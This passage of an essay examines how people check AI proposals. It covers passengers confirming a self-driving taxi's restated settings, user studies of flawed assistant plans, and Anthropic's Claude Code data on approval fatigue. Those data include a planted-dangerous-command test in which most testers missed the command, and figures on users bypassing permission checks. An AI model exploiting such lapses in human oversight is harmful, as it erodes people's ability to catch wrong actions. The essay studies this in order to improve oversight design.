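| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 10% | 44% |
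| Set alarms | Correct | 6% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 13% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 19% | 6% |

A second group of 64 also saw the plans without being able to edit them. Averaged over both groups, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones. Since d and f were equal, a participant's yes or no gave essentially no information about whether the plan was sound.

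Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. Some flawed plans still worked, and the trip plan usually failed because the assistant chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. The currency and flight plans give a cleaner comparison. The currency plan failed every time because it put two transactions into one step and the assistant could perform only one action per step, which left one transaction undone. Eleven percent of the group distrusted that plan, while 13% distrusted the flight plan, which almost always worked.

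People judged the currency errand much more accurately after it had run. In the same group, 11% had distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the result. In the second group, which could intervene during the run, the share rose from 20% to 44%. About half still failed to notice that the transaction had not taken place, but the improvement supports letting passengers object after they have felt a change. There were few false alarms, as roughly one person in ten misjudged the flight booking.

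He and colleagues also let two further groups edit the plans. Editing fixed some of the currency exchanges, and 10% to 13% now succeeded. But participants also edited the three plans that were already correct, and the average quality of all three fell. In the groups that could not intervene during the run, 75% of alarm settings were correct with editing and 95% without. The same could happen in the Delft loop, where each objection makes the model choose all the settings again, so a passenger who objects to a good proposal may get a worse one.

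She may also trust the second proposal too readily. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a customisation bias, in which people trust a system's output too much because they believe it reflects their own input. A passenger who has just said "keep it safe" might accept the next description because it contains the word "safety", and not notice that the target speed is still too high for her.

These participants were checking someone else's errands, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The currency flaw also depended on a system rule they had learned in a tutorial. A passenger can compare the proposal with what she wants, and she will experience the consequences. Both should help her notice a wrong proposal, but the study does not show how much.

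### The fiftieth permission prompt

Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these repeated requests led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't show by itself that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a command. But a programmer may reject a sound plan because she has thought of something better, and neither percentage measures how often people notice a wrong proposal.

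Anthropic measured detection in a separate experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automatic classifier judged the same commands:

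| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. They rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people and software tended to miss the same ones. A human check helps most when the person knows something the software doesn't, as a passenger knows what she meant.

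Testers detected the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. This looks like habituation, where people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. It's unclear from the account of the experiment how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If fast, careless testers got through more prompts before it appeared, part of the drop would be due to their carelessness rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

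Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the figures in August 2026 to justify making its own classifier, instead of these prompts, the default for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic also gives no false-rejection rate for the testers, so the 13.6% can't show how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, and a technical command is harder to judge than "drive faster".

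The design would still suit a car well. Researchers could have passengers make ordinary requests in a simulator, replace one restatement per passenger with a wrong one, and count how many passengers object. A comparison group given only correct restatements would provide the false-rejection rate. Passengers would have little reason to become suspicious with only one planted error per ride.

### Something to compare the proposal with

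In these studies, people had to judge whether something would work, was true or was safe. The simplest kind of confirmation only requires a person to compare a sentence with what she has just said. For example, pilots read altitudes back to air traffic controllers, and nurses read telephoned medication orders back to doctors. The controller knows which altitude she gave, so she can check the readback without relying on the pilot's understanding.

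A passenger who made a clear request has such a standard when the taxi asks her to confirm a proposal. "I'm feeling dizzy" is a weaker standard, because several remedies would fit. When the car makes a proposal because the scene has changed, she has no standard, since she didn't ask for anything, and her approval will be the weakest evidence that the proposal is right.

A car could ask the dizzy passenger "What would help?" before describing its plan, so that she has her own answer to compare with the proposal. The cadets likewise had to identify the target themselves before they saw any advice. If the passenger says "slower, please" and the car proposes gentler steering at the same speed, she has something specific to object to.

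As another approach, Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, but they did not test this. A passenger who hears "Gentler turns, a lower speed, or stop the car?" can't answer with an automatic yes, but an inattentive passenger may choose badly. Suppose 20 of 100 requests come from people who aren't listening. If they say yes to a single proposal that is right 97% of the time, they accept 0.6 wrong proposals on average. If they choose at random among three options, they pick about 13 wrong ones. If they always take the first option and the car puts its best guess first, the figure is 0.6 again. A list therefore makes sense when the model is unsure what the passenger wants, as long as the most likely option comes first.

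### Wording that could turn out to be wrong

General reassurances about safety fit almost any proposal, whereas "Up to 72 kilometres an hour" would startle someone who had asked for a gentler ride. Designers can test whether their descriptions are specific enough before anyone rides in the car. They could collect the model's descriptions for "be quick", "be gentle" and "drive normally", shuffle them, and ask people to match each one to its request. If people can't do this at a desk, a passenger in a moving car has little chance of noticing that she has heard the wrong description. The model writes a new description each time, so the test would have to cover many samples, including some for requests that the model misread.

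Extra detail can make a message harder for the listener to understand. When two drones reported events at once, 64% of crowd workers who saw short messages understood both events, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving only what the operator needs for an immediate decision. The two groups were small and watched different recordings, so the 16-point difference is uncertain. The result still suggests starting the sentence with the fact most likely to reveal an error, such as a new target speed, and leaving out general reassurance.

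### How often the car asks

Whether habituation becomes a problem depends on how often the car asks for confirmation. A passenger who makes two requests per trip would hear her fiftieth question on her twenty-fifth trip, perhaps months after the first. Anthropic's figures cover prompts within one session and do not show whether the effect builds up when questions are spread out like this. If the car also proposed new settings whenever the traffic changed, say every five minutes, she would reach 50 questions in just over four hours of driving.

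Asking about every change could lose its advantage if passengers notice a smaller share of errors when questions are frequent. In the earlier comparison, a car that asked about all 100 requests gave passengers a chance to catch all eight misreadings, and one that asked only about the 25 changes affecting safety gave them a chance to catch four. The comparison assumed the same detection rate under both policies. At the coding testers' rates, passengers would catch 5% of the eight errors, or 0.4, under the first policy and 17% of the four, or 0.7, under the second. Those rates may not apply to cars, but passengers would catch more errors under the second policy whenever asking less often more than doubled their detection rate.

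Asking only about important changes also has a drawback, because a passenger who learns that the car does this may take the absence of a question to mean that nothing important has changed. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

People who tire of the questions also look for ways to stop them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing permissions, most of them broad enough to allow almost any command. Car designers should expect passengers to want the same. A safer option would be a narrow standing permission, such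 as "You can always drive more gently without asking me", which would still require the car to ask before driving faster.

### What a no costs

In the Delft system, saying yes ends the conversation, while a passenger who says no has to explain what she wants instead, listen to a second description and answer again. With the longer descriptions, this takes about 50 seconds in all, compared with 25 for a yes. She may also find it hard to put her objection into words if she only senses that something is wrong. A passenger who feels ill therefore has good reason to accept the first proposal that sounds helpful.

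Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. The Delft loop is at level 5. Moving it to level 6 would spare the passenger the trouble of saying yes, but the new settings would also take effect if she was unsure, distracted or slow to answer.

A designer can make refusing easier. "No" could keep the current settings, with the car answering "All right, no change", and the passenger could explain what she wanted later or not at all. She would probably reject more of the right proposals too. If she mistakenly rejected a faster ride, she would lose a few minutes at most. If she had asked for gentler driving because she felt sick, a mistaken no would leave her feeling sick, so the car should offer an alternative straight away.

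A person can also reject a change more easily if she can try it first and undo it without explaining why. A trial can reveal effects that show up on an ordinary stretch of road, such as harder cornering. But the clear-road settings that led to the simulated collision on the ramp might have felt pleasant on an open motorway.
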